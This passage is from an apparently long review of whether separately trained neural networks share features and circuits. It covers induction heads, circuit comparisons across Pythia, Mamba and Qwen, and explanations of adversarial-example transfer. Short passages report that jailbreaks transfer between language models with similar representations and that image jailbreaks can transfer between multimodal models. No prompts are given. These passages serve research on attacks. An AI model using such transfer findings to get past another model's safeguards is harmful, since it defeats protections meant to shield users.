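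Among untrained networks, universality was unrelated to how well they predicted the macaque data, but it still had a correlation of 0.67 with how well they predicted people's choices. Some of the link with human judgments may therefore come from architecture and the pictures. In a separate test, further training to match human judgments increased universality in eight of nine models.

### Do interpretable features recur more often?

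Mahner and colleagues asked online participants to label 1,059 representative dimensions. For each one, they looked at the 64 pictures with the highest weights and judged whether the pictures shared a concept, a visual property such as colour, both, or neither. Participants found no common property in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the most universal dimensions involved a concept, such as food or animals.

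Participants often disagreed about the labels, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Dimensions tended to be more universal when the names of the objects better predicted their weights, with a correlation of over 0.6. There was no correlation between a dimension's universality and how well simple image statistics, such as brightness and colour, predicted its weights.

The language model studies also suggest that recurring features are easier to interpret. In Paulo and Belrose's data, entries that recurred in more SAEs had better explanations on average, and Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfectly scored explanations among stable entries as among unstable ones. Both studies compared SAEs trained on the same network, so their results are only indirect evidence about separately trained networks. Gurnee and colleagues sorted only the universal neurons into families, so they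 didn't directly compare how interpretable universal and other neurons are, though the other neurons' activations looked less selective.

Interpretable features may recur more often because they reflect categories in the data that are useful to many networks. People may also find a dimension easier to understand if it follows familiar categories, and many of these vision models were trained on object-category labels. These explanations are compatible, and the study's photographs of everyday objects, sorted into named categories, would favour both.

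Either way, the ratings indicate roughly how much a focus on interpretable features could inflate estimates of universality. If a researcher took 100 of the least universal dimensions and 100 of the most universal, then discarded those she couldn't interpret, she would keep 22 of the first group and 96 of the second. Highly universal dimensions would rise from 50% to 81% of her sample.

Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarities between pictures. This loss had almost no correlation (0.01) with the dimension's universality, the degree to which other models shared it. Dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its similarity structure as shared ones, so a researcher who understood only the shared dimensions would miss a large part of how the model organises pictures.

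## Do the same circuits appear in different language models?

Even if two language models have the same features, they may not have the same circuits. The best evidence for shared circuits concerns induction heads.

### Induction heads

Suppose a model has read "red fox ran red" and has to predict the next word. If the earlier pattern repeats, the answer is "fox". An induction circuit gives this answer in two steps, with a different attention head for each:

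1. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of "fox" then holds the information that the previous word was "red".
2. An induction head in a later layer operates at the second "red". It attends to the position that holds "the previous word was red", which is the position of "fox", and raises the score of "fox" as the next word.

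This works for any pair of words, even pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore looked for induction heads by giving models random sequences of tokens, each twice in a row. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy and raised that token's score.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed early in training in models of every size with at least two layers. In the larger models, they formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

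The second step uses the result of the first, which explains why ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that each position carried a blend of its own token and the one before, which makes the first step unnecessary. One-layer models with this change did show the sudden improvement. This is good evidence for the two-step account, because it correctly predicted the behavior of a kind of model that nobody had trained before.

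Some of their larger models also show why they called recurring attention patterns only "kind of analogous" to recurring features. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attend to the same tokens as induction heads but *lower* those tokens' scores, so a researcher who compared only attention patterns would match heads with opposite effects. Olsson and colleagues worked out from the weights of small models that an induction head outputs roughly the identity of the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token.

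The evidence for large models is weaker. Disabling the induction heads in small models greatly reduced their use of earlier text, but Olsson and colleagues didn't run this experiment on the large ones. All their models trained on the same text also saw it in the same order, which could help explain the similar timing. However, small models trained only on books went through the same change.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in two-layer models. His group replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution remained. The replacement preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a simple matching rule preserved about 65%, and also matching pairs of tokens preserved another 10%. So even in tiny models, the textbook description leaves out about a quarter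 of what an induction head contributes.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reported that three or four heads were necessary for continuing repeated sequences in each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. In OLMoE, removing four induction heads cut accuracy from 4.8% to zero. But removing random heads from the same layers cut it to 1.3%, so most of the drop wasn't specific to the induction heads. The result was cleaner in OLMo 1B, where removing random heads didn't reduce accuracy, but accuracy there was only 1% to begin with.

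### The same steps with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models. They looked most closely at the earlier example of completing "Ann and Ben went out. Ben gave the key to", a task that researchers call indirect object identification. Others had already worked out the circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. In Pythia, it has three steps:

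1. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "Ben" has occurred twice.
2. A second group uses this information to steer later heads away from "Ben".
3. "Name-mover" heads attend to "Ann" and copy it to the output, while "copy-suppression" heads lower the score of "Ben".

For each step, Tigges and colleagues disrupted the relevant heads and measured how much the model's preference for the right name dropped. They divided this by the drop from disrupting every component that could have had the same influence. Once the circuit had formed, this ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It stayed fairly stable for the rest of the 300-billion-token training run, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

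The particular heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-weight model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, while the algorithm stayed the same. A diagram of the circuit at 10 billion tokens would have been out of date by the end of training. If heads can change roles during a single training run, it would be surprising to find the same set in every model.

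The models also differed in some details. The 160-million-weight model didn't use the heads that specialise in detecting repeated tokens, but larger ones did. Copy-suppression heads helped with the task in Pythia but had made GPT-2 Small worse at it. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 on the four tasks studied.

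These results fit weak universality well, at least within one family. All the Pythia models have similar designs and learned from the same text, so comparing them can't show whether the task alone would produce the same algorithm. The tasks were also simple enough for small models to do, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder ones may allow a greater variety of solutions.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) also found that some attention heads vary between models that differ only in their random seed. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with up to 50 seeds for each. They gave the models the same 100 prompts and matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the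 fifth.

The perfect score doesn't show that each early-layer head has its own counterpart in another model. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early layers resemble one another, so a head there could easily match well without having a counterpart. The low scores in the middle layers are more informative, but they don't establish that the models run different algorithms, since different heads can carry out the same steps. Adding a form of weight decay during training made heads considerably more stable in the deeper models, with almost no effect on how well those models predicted text.

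### A model without attention

If induction is a good way to predict text, it should also appear in models without attention heads. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Universality* using Mamba, an architecture that reads text from left to right and keeps a running summary called its state. They compared a 130-million-weight Mamba with a 160-million-weight Pythia. Both were trained on the same text, split into the same tokens.

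They first compared features. They trained an SAE on every layer of both models, then found the Mamba feature that correlated best with each Pythia feature over a million tokens. For comparison, they did the same with a Pythia model from another seed and with a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia:

| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same model | 0.81 |
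| SAEs on a Pythia from another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Each score is the best of hundreds of thousands of candidates, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the scores themselves. Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Retraining the SAEs had a much larger effect, which alone reduced a perfect score of 1 to 0.81.

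More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but features with near-perfect matches mostly responded to a single token, such as a suffix or a digit. Heap and colleagues later showed that SAEs can find features like these even in untrained networks. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples.

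They then examined Mamba's induction circuit and found it similar in structure to the one in transformers, except for what they call an "off-by-one" difference. Mamba often writes information about a token into its state at the *next* position. In the earlier example, information about "red" would enter the state when the model processes "fox". A convolution does this by mixing each token with the few before it. It seems to do much the same job as a previous-token head, by linking each word to its predecessor.

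This is better evidence that the task favours the algorithm than any comparison between transformers. It also shows how little of the circuit has to stay the same, because Mamba has no attention heads. But the comparison of circuits was qualitative and concerned one of the simplest known algorithms in language models.

### Differences between families

Studies from 2026 found clear differences between model families on another simple task, comparing numbers. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. Qwen models had very consistent circuits, in which a small set of attention heads wrote the relevant information. In other families, this information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. All these models can do the task, so the study concludes that similar behaviour doesn't imply similar mechanisms.

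*Beyond Patching* (2026) found a similar contrast between two small models. GPT-2 Small relied mostly on two attention heads to complete a phrase like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Pythia-160M used five heads, along with MLP components in two late layers. Those MLP components also helped it match verbs with their subjects.

These results are evidence against strong universality only if models from different families are considered to be trained in similar ways. They also don't rule out weak universality, because one model could use two heads and another five to carry out the same procedure.

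Some of the consistency within a family may come from its architecture and from how researchers disable heads. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) ranked heads by their importance for the task with names:

| Model | Layers of the five most important heads |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | All in layer 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | All in layer 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All in layer 0 |
| Pythia-160M | 1, 3, 7, 8 and 11 |
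| Pythia-1.4B | 0, 10, 12, 15 and 23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16, 23, 24, 25 and 27 |

The important attention heads in each Qwen model cluster in one layer, while Pythia's are spread out. But Qwen's heads work in groups that share some of their weights, so disabling the shared part disables the whole group. The top five heads in each Qwen model also have consecutive numbers. The Qwen models do resemble each other, then, but partly because of these shared weights, and their clusters are not all in the same place. The smallest model's is in layer 23, and the others' are in layer 0.

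### Shared circuits in vision models

In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues found more agreement when they compared features instead of heads. For each pair of large vision models, they trained one tool to describe the computation across all layers of both models using a shared list of features. They then reduced each model's circuit for a category, such as "rabbit", to the features it needed most.

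For each pair of models, typically a few hundred features survived in both circuits. These features alone gave 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features on the shared list survived in only one model's circuit, which shows that networks can share a feature without using it in the same way. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute this to the weight that each model gives to concepts they both represent.

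This is impressive evidence of common computation, but the percentages compare the shared part with the full circuits, not with the original models. The tool was also trained on both models at once, which favours shared features, as joint training does with SAEs. Testing pairs that include an untrained network would show how much of the agreement comes from joint training.

### Many diagrams for one mechanism

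Studies can disagree partly because circuit diagrams are hard to compare. The order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, like the order of neurons, and two models may have different numbers of heads.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, avoided comparing the positions of heads between models. They measured which heads mattered for verb agreement in 29 languages, compared the languages within each model, and then checked whether the same pattern held in five model families. In every family, the heads that mattered were similar across languages that conjugate their verbs. This is a sound way to find a regularity across models, but it can't show whether the models' circuits are alike.

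Circuit diagrams can also differ when the mechanism is the same, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated within single models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The models' main task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words, as induction heads do. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

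To extract a circuit, they started with all the connections in the model and removed those that made little difference to its output. Overlap is again the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either:

| Model | Overlap, same frequency band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
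| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

The last column covers connections that appeared in the circuits for only one condition. Makou and colleagues added these to the connections that all five conditions shared, and measured how much accuracy improved. A transfer efficiency of 97% means that the added connections improved accuracy on words from other conditions 97% as much as on words from their own, so they were hardly specialised.

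Other tests gave consistent results. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the fully shared core and the complete circuit. The researchers also copied activations from a run on words of one frequency into a run on words of another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, and did so almost equally often whether or not the two runs used words of similar frequency.

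To check that the transfer test could distinguish different circuits, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and use a memorised table after another. In the six models where separate experiments had confirmed that the two methods used different parts of the model, the extra connections for one method did not help with the other.

These results weaken many apparent refutations of universality. Two circuits extracted from a single Pythia-1.4B overlap by only about 0.37, so the same overlap between two different models, even with their components matched perfectly, doesn't show that they use different mechanisms. A fair comparison extracts each model's circuit several times and uses the overlap within each model as the ceiling.

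Makou and colleagues tested only Pythia. They repeated the main comparisons on only one other task, verb agreement, with similar results. They claim that different diagrams aren't enough to establish different mechanisms, not that all differences between circuits are unimportant.

### Several mechanisms in one diagram

The opposite error is also possible, because one diagram can combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by deliberately mixing an addition task with one that requires remembering what is in each box, for example that box D holds a key and box C a rose.

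In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition did not work on the boxes task, and the circuit for boxes barely worked on addition. Rai and colleagues also extracted a single circuit from an equal mixture of examples from both tasks. It reproduced 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on boxes, at least as much as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Its performance gave no sign that it combined two mechanisms, but most of its connections belonged to only one of the two separate circuits.

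The same thing can happen by accident within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and extracted a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They then tested whether the circuit for one variant also worked for another in the same model:

| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
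|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the larger failures was in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A circuit for questions about the first item in the list reproduced 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth item. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms. A one-way failure is harder to interpret because one mechanism may include the other.

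This weakens apparent confirmations of universality. Suppose one model uses the same mechanism for every box, while another uses it only for the first few and a second mechanism for the rest. If a researcher extracts one circuit per model from a mixed set of questions, both circuits could perform well and share many parts. She would then report a shared circuit for remembering boxes, although the models use different mechanisms on half the questions. To avoid this, she would have to compare the models on each variant separately.

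Together, the two studies suggest that overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits share a mechanism. Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits with an overlap of 0.37, while the pairs that failed both ways in Rai and colleagues' study had a median overlap of 0.45. The studies used different extraction methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but it would be hard to choose a threshold that separates shared mechanisms from different ones.

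The repeated-sequence task was the only one that every pair of variants passed. Induction heads perform this task, so the most popular example of a universal circuit may also be unusually uniform. Success on it is weak evidence that circuits will match on tasks that a model can do in several ways.

### Swapping the parts

A claim that two models share a circuit needs a causal test, in which a researcher moves part of the computation from one model to the other and checks whether the behaviour survives. The task with names provides a simple example:

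1. Model A reads "Ann and Ben went out. Ann gave the key to". The researcher records the output of the heads that carry the information about which name occurred twice.
2. Model B reads the same sentence with "Ben" as the giver, so its normal answer is "Ann".
3. The researcher translates the recorded output into model B's activations and puts it in place of the output of the matching heads.
4. If the two groups of heads do the same job, model B should now answer "Ben".

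The translation is necessary because different models store information along different directions, but it is also the easiest step to get wrong. To avoid the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with flexible maps, the researcher should use a linear map, fit it on unrelated text, and test it on new names.

She also needs two comparisons. One is the same swap between two copies of model B trained from different seeds, which shows how well the method can work, so she doesn't mistake a bad translation for a different circuit. The other is a swap using heads from another task's circuit. This shows how much of the effect comes from general-purpose parts, which Li and Subramani found in circuits for very different tasks.

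Thasarathan and colleagues have come closest to such a test between large models. They used their shared features to transfer a category from one vision model to another without training the second model further. This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between diagrams, because the transferred parts had to work with the rest of the new model. A harder test would be to transfer the category to a third model that was not used to train the shared features.

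## Does the transfer of attacks between models show that they share features?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually in a way people wouldn't notice, to make a model get it wrong. For instance, a classifier might label a photograph "dog" when it plainly shows a cat. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an input made to mislead one network also misleads another. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), they can transfer between networks with different architectures or training data, and even from a neural network to a decision tree, which classifies inputs by a series of simple tests.

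Random changes of the same size usually have no effect, so it is surprising that a change tailored to one network also works on another. A natural explanation is that both networks rely on the same features and the change manipulates those features. If so, attack transfer would be a convenient test of universality, because it doesn't require researchers to match neurons or SAE entries.

### Robust and non-robust features

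Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made the best-known argument for this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it still correlates after the worst small change an attacker could make to each input.

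Suppose a fur score averages 1 for cats and −1 for cars, and a small change to the image can shift it by at most 0.2. Cats still average at least 0.8 after the change, so the score is robust. A score for a faint texture might average 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for cars. If a small change can also shift this score by 0.2, the average for cats can fall to −0.1, so the texture is useful but non-robust.

Training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using such textures, especially if the data contain many of them. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exploit these non-robust features. Since the features are patterns in the data, networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same ones, so attacks will transfer.

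"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tested whether adversarial changes contain useful patterns. The researchers gave each training image a random label, then changed the image slightly so that a standard network would predict that label. An image labeled "ship" might still look like a cat. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

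If the changes had exploited only meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have done no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It did far better:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
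| Changed images, same new label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the stricter test. With random labels, the changes might also have slightly altered robust features, and the new network could have learned from those. In the stricter test, every cat might be labelled "ship", so a network that learned what cats visibly look like would call an ordinary cat a ship. The new network still scored well above chance, which is strong evidence that the changes contained patterns useful for recognising real images.

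The evidence about transfer is less direct. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with the network ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones most often fooled by ResNet-50's adversarial examples after normal training. Their account predicts this, but five architectures is a small sample, and those most like ResNet-50 might have scored highest on both measures for other reasons.

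Some adversarial examples seem to exploit quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed examples that didn't transfer and found that networks trained on them couldn't classify ordinary images. His result fits their account of transfer, but it also means non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only in supervised classification, where networks learn from labelled examples. It argues that a truly useful feature should also give good representations under other kinds of training. So networks trained for other purposes may not share non-robust features, even if classifiers do.

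### Same mistake, different mistake

If two networks use the same features in the same way, a change to an image that makes one mistake a cat for a dog should make the other do the same. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues tested this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), using three image datasets with ten classes each. When an adversarial example fooled a second network, that network usually gave the same wrong answer as the first. Picking among the nine wrong answers at random would have produced agreement only 11% of the time, although this baseline is somewhat too low because some confusions are common even without an attack.

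Very similar networks also made different mistakes. In one test, two networks had the same architecture and starting weights, yet about 20% of the adversarial examples led the second network to a different wrong answer from the first. Waseda and colleagues suggest that a single change to an image can add both dog-like and frog-like patterns, which the two networks weigh differently. Two networks can therefore share features and still respond differently to an attack.

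### Do robust networks share more?

Researchers can make a network more robust by adding correctly labeled adversarial examples to its training. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) connected this to the universality hypothesis by asking whether robust features are more universal than non-robust ones.

In one study, researchers rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by one particular network could help to classify them. A separately trained standard network classified 58.3% of the images correctly when the features came from another standard network, 79.9% when they came from a slightly robust one, and 56.3% when they came from the most robust network in the comparison. Adversarial examples made for slightly robust networks also transferred better, most clearly when they were designed to produce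 a specific wrong answer.

Springer and colleagues propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, recognisable patterns. The texture of a dog's nose is one such part. Several parts may predict "dog" equally well, so two standard networks can learn to use different ones. Robust networks have to rely more on the larger pattern, so their features can vary less from one network to another.

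*Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that adversarial examples made for robust networks transfer well, and attributed this to general visual concepts that many models use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that robust classifiers were sensitive to similar parts of the input even when their architectures differed, while the similarity between standard classifiers was close to zero on the same measure. Training for robustness may therefore create much of this agreement, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about the standard networks that most researchers study.

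In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied changes that are called universal because each misleads a network on many different images. When magnified, these changes often resemble the class they push towards, such as a bird or a car, whereas changes made for a single image look like noise. Although the universal changes were more recognisable, they transferred less, both to a network trained from another seed and to one with a different architecture. They also contained less useful information. In a version of the relabelled-image experiment, they led to an accuracy of 23.2%, compared with 74.5% for ordinary adversarial changes.

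Networks therefore don't necessarily share the patterns that people can recognise. Park and colleagues conclude that networks share fewer of the features behind these changes. But they use transfer as a proxy for shared features, so their result can't also be evidence that the proxy is valid.

### Similar boundaries

A rival explanation is that attacks transfer because the two networks have nearby decision boundaries, the places where a classifier's answer switches from one class to another. An attack that moves an input across one network's boundary can then move it across the other's too. If this is right, transfer should depend on how far the attack goes past the first boundary and how far apart the two boundaries are.

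In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured these distances for classifiers of handwritten digits. In the direction of an attack, the average digit was 1.64 units from one neural network's boundary, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first. An attack that went slightly past the first boundary would therefore usually cross the second as well. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions.

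This account is compatible with shared features, since networks that use the same features would tend to have similar boundaries. But models can have similar boundaries without similar internal parts. One of the models Tramèr and colleagues compared was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixels and has no hidden layers in which to form features or circuits.

The near-linear account explains why even such simple models are vulnerable. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If a linear classifier gives each number a weight of 1 or −1, and every number changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 31. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by only about 0.6. On this account, neural networks are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

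Attacks then transfer if different models learn similar weights. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow illustrates this with two logistic regressions trained on different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s. They learned similar weights, so the same changes to an image should mislead both. This account predicts transfer between nearly linear models that do the same task, whatever their internal structure.

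Tramèr and colleagues also showed that a change can work on several models without being designed for any of them. They shifted each 3 slightly in the direction of the average 7, and each 7 in the direction of the average 3:

| Model | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic (also uses products of pixels) | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected neural network | 99.3% | 43% |
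| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 76% |

The shift came entirely from the data, so a successful transfer may be better evidence about the data than about the networks. But the convolutional network was much less vulnerable, so the difference between the averages is only part of the explanation.

Attacks can also transfer to systems whose features people designed by hand. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) took adversarial images made for a neural network and tested them on classifiers that used a fixed formula to measure the edges in an image. Accuracy fell by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original level. The network may well have learned to detect edges too, but the formula wasn't learned, so this isn't convergence between two trained networks. The evidence is fairly weak, because four of the five kinds of classifier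 scored only 23% to 41% on ordinary images in preliminary tests, and such poor classifiers might be sensitive to many kinds of disturbance.

One experiment by Tramèr and colleagues does support the link between transfer and features. Attacks initially transferred between their linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every training image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Neither pixel is informative alone, so the linear model couldn't use this clue, but the quadratic model could by multiplying the two. After retraining, both models were still vulnerable, but attacks no longer transferred in either direction because the models had learned different features. The clue was artificial, though, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether real data contain anything similar.

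A high transfer rate for one kind of attack doesn't mean that two networks share most of their weaknesses. For two convolutional networks, an attack on one misled the other 68% of the time. But when Tramèr and colleagues looked for independent directions of attack, they found an average of 15 per image that misled the first network, and only about 2 of those also misled the second. For two fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions misled the first, and 25 of those also misled the second.

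### Interference between features

Another explanation is that attacks exploit the interference between overlapping features in superposition. When a network reads off the strength of feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the feature's real strength, v is each feature's direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. Suppose 100 other features are each active at 0.1 and each overlaps with feature j by 0.1. Together they add 1, as much as feature j would add at full strength. Ordinary images almost never activate features in such an unlucky combination, but an adversarial image can.

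In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, using small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and training them to be robust reduced their superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, adversarial images activated up to 2.8 times as many SAE features as ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis think superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between models, but they didn't test this.

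In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested their prediction that attacks would transfer when two networks arranged their features in similar ways, so that the same features interfered with each other. Their networks received evidence for several classes and had to report which class had the most. The evidence passed through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes, which forced the networks to use superposition.

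The researchers varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together. When the evidence for each class was independent, networks trained from different seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs that tended to occur together, 33% of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

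The 5% result shows that a failed transfer is poor evidence that two networks have different features. These networks all represented evidence for the same classes and were more than 95% accurate, but attacks rarely transferred between them because the classes interfered in different ways.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers from five seeds and compared how the directions for different classes overlapped. The patterns of overlap had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between seeds. The researchers suggest that the data shape these patterns, since classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tend to have similar directions. This makes their explanation plausible for real images, but they measured transfer rates only on the artificial task.

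### Language models

The most familiar attacks on language models are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give harmful answers it was trained to refuse. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examined 380 pairs drawn from 20 open-weight models and found that jailbreak transfer was more predictable when the two models' representations were more similar. In about 30% of the pairs, both models came from the same family, so shared designs and training data could explain part of the relationship.

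### Changing inputs and changing activations

An attack can change a network's input or change its activations directly. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on inputs can transfer between networks, but attacks on activations transfer only if the two networks' representations are geometrically aligned.

Their proof uses two networks that compute exactly the same function with different internal coordinates. Suppose each network has two neurons in its last hidden layer. Whenever the first network's activations are (p, q), the second network's are (q, −p). They calculate their outputs like this:

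Network 1: output = 0.6 × first activation + 0.8 × second activation

Network 2: output = 0.8 × first activation − 0.6 × second activation

An image that produces activations (3, 4) in network 1 produces (4, −3) in network 2, and both networks output 5. Any change to the image affects both outputs equally, so attacks on inputs transfer perfectly. But if an attacker adds (−3, −4) directly to the activations of both networks, network 1's activations become (0, 0) and its output falls to 0, while network 2's become (1, −7) and its output is still 5.

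In larger networks, a random rotation makes attacks on activations very unlikely to transfer. Gupta and colleagues calculate how much an attack designed for one network would affect a randomly rotated copy. With 512 dimensions, their formula gives an effect on the copy that averages about 3.5% of the size of the effect on the original, and half the time the attack pushes the copy's output the wrong way.

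They found the same contrast in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks on images worked about as well on new networks as on the ones they were made for, or slightly less well. Attacks on activations rarely transferred, although those on an early layer did somewhat more often. In language models, attacks on internal representations transferred only between models whose representations were closely aligned.

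This may explain why other researchers found that image jailbreaks didn't transfer between models that take both pictures and text. In many such models, a separate component converts the picture into activations for a language model. Gupta and colleagues therefore consider changing the picture to be closer to changing the activations than to changing the text. They found that image jailbreaks could transfer when the models' representations were similar enough.

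The proof also limits what input attacks can show about universality. If two networks compute the same function, every input attack transfers between them, even if their circuits differ. The two switch networks described earlier have different circuits but give the same output for every setting of the switches, so any change to the switches affects both outputs in the same way. Transfer is therefore evidence that two networks behave alike on unusual inputs. This is more informative than equal accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it is only weak evidence that the networks have the same circuits or store their features along the same directions.

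### What the networks have in common

Most experiments on transfer compare networks that already have a lot in common. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied classifiers that try to recognise AI-generated or manipulated media. Transfer depended strongly on whether two detectors shared an underlying architecture, pretraining or training data. Each factor mattered more for some types of attack than others, so a pair of networks doesn't have a single transfer rate that could measure how many features they share.

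Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that adversarial examples made for VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but not the other way round. Shared features could still explain this difference. If VGG-16 used 40 features and Inception-v2 used those 40 plus 60 others, Inception-v2 would share every feature attacked in VGG-16, but VGG-16 would lack most of the features that could be attacked in Inception-v2. But VGG-16's examples might also transfer well for reasons unrelated to how many features the two networks share.

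An attack that transfers between two image classifiers is good evidence that both are sensitive to some of the same input patterns. To find out whether shared features are responsible, researchers would have to look inside both networks. They could identify matching features using ordinary images, then check whether an adversarial image changes those features in both networks. If undoing those changes restored the right answer in both, and undoing equally large changes to other features didn't, shared features would be the best explanation.

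## Do brains and artificial networks arrive at the same features?

Researchers built nearly all the networks discussed so far with a few standard methods, which may be why they resemble each other. An animal's brain is a more independent comparison because it grows from genes and learns without labelled photographs. If brains and artificial networks have the same features, shared engineering is a less likely explanation. Biologists have long drawn a similar distinction between likeness due to shared origins and likeness that arose independently.

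### Relatives and strangers

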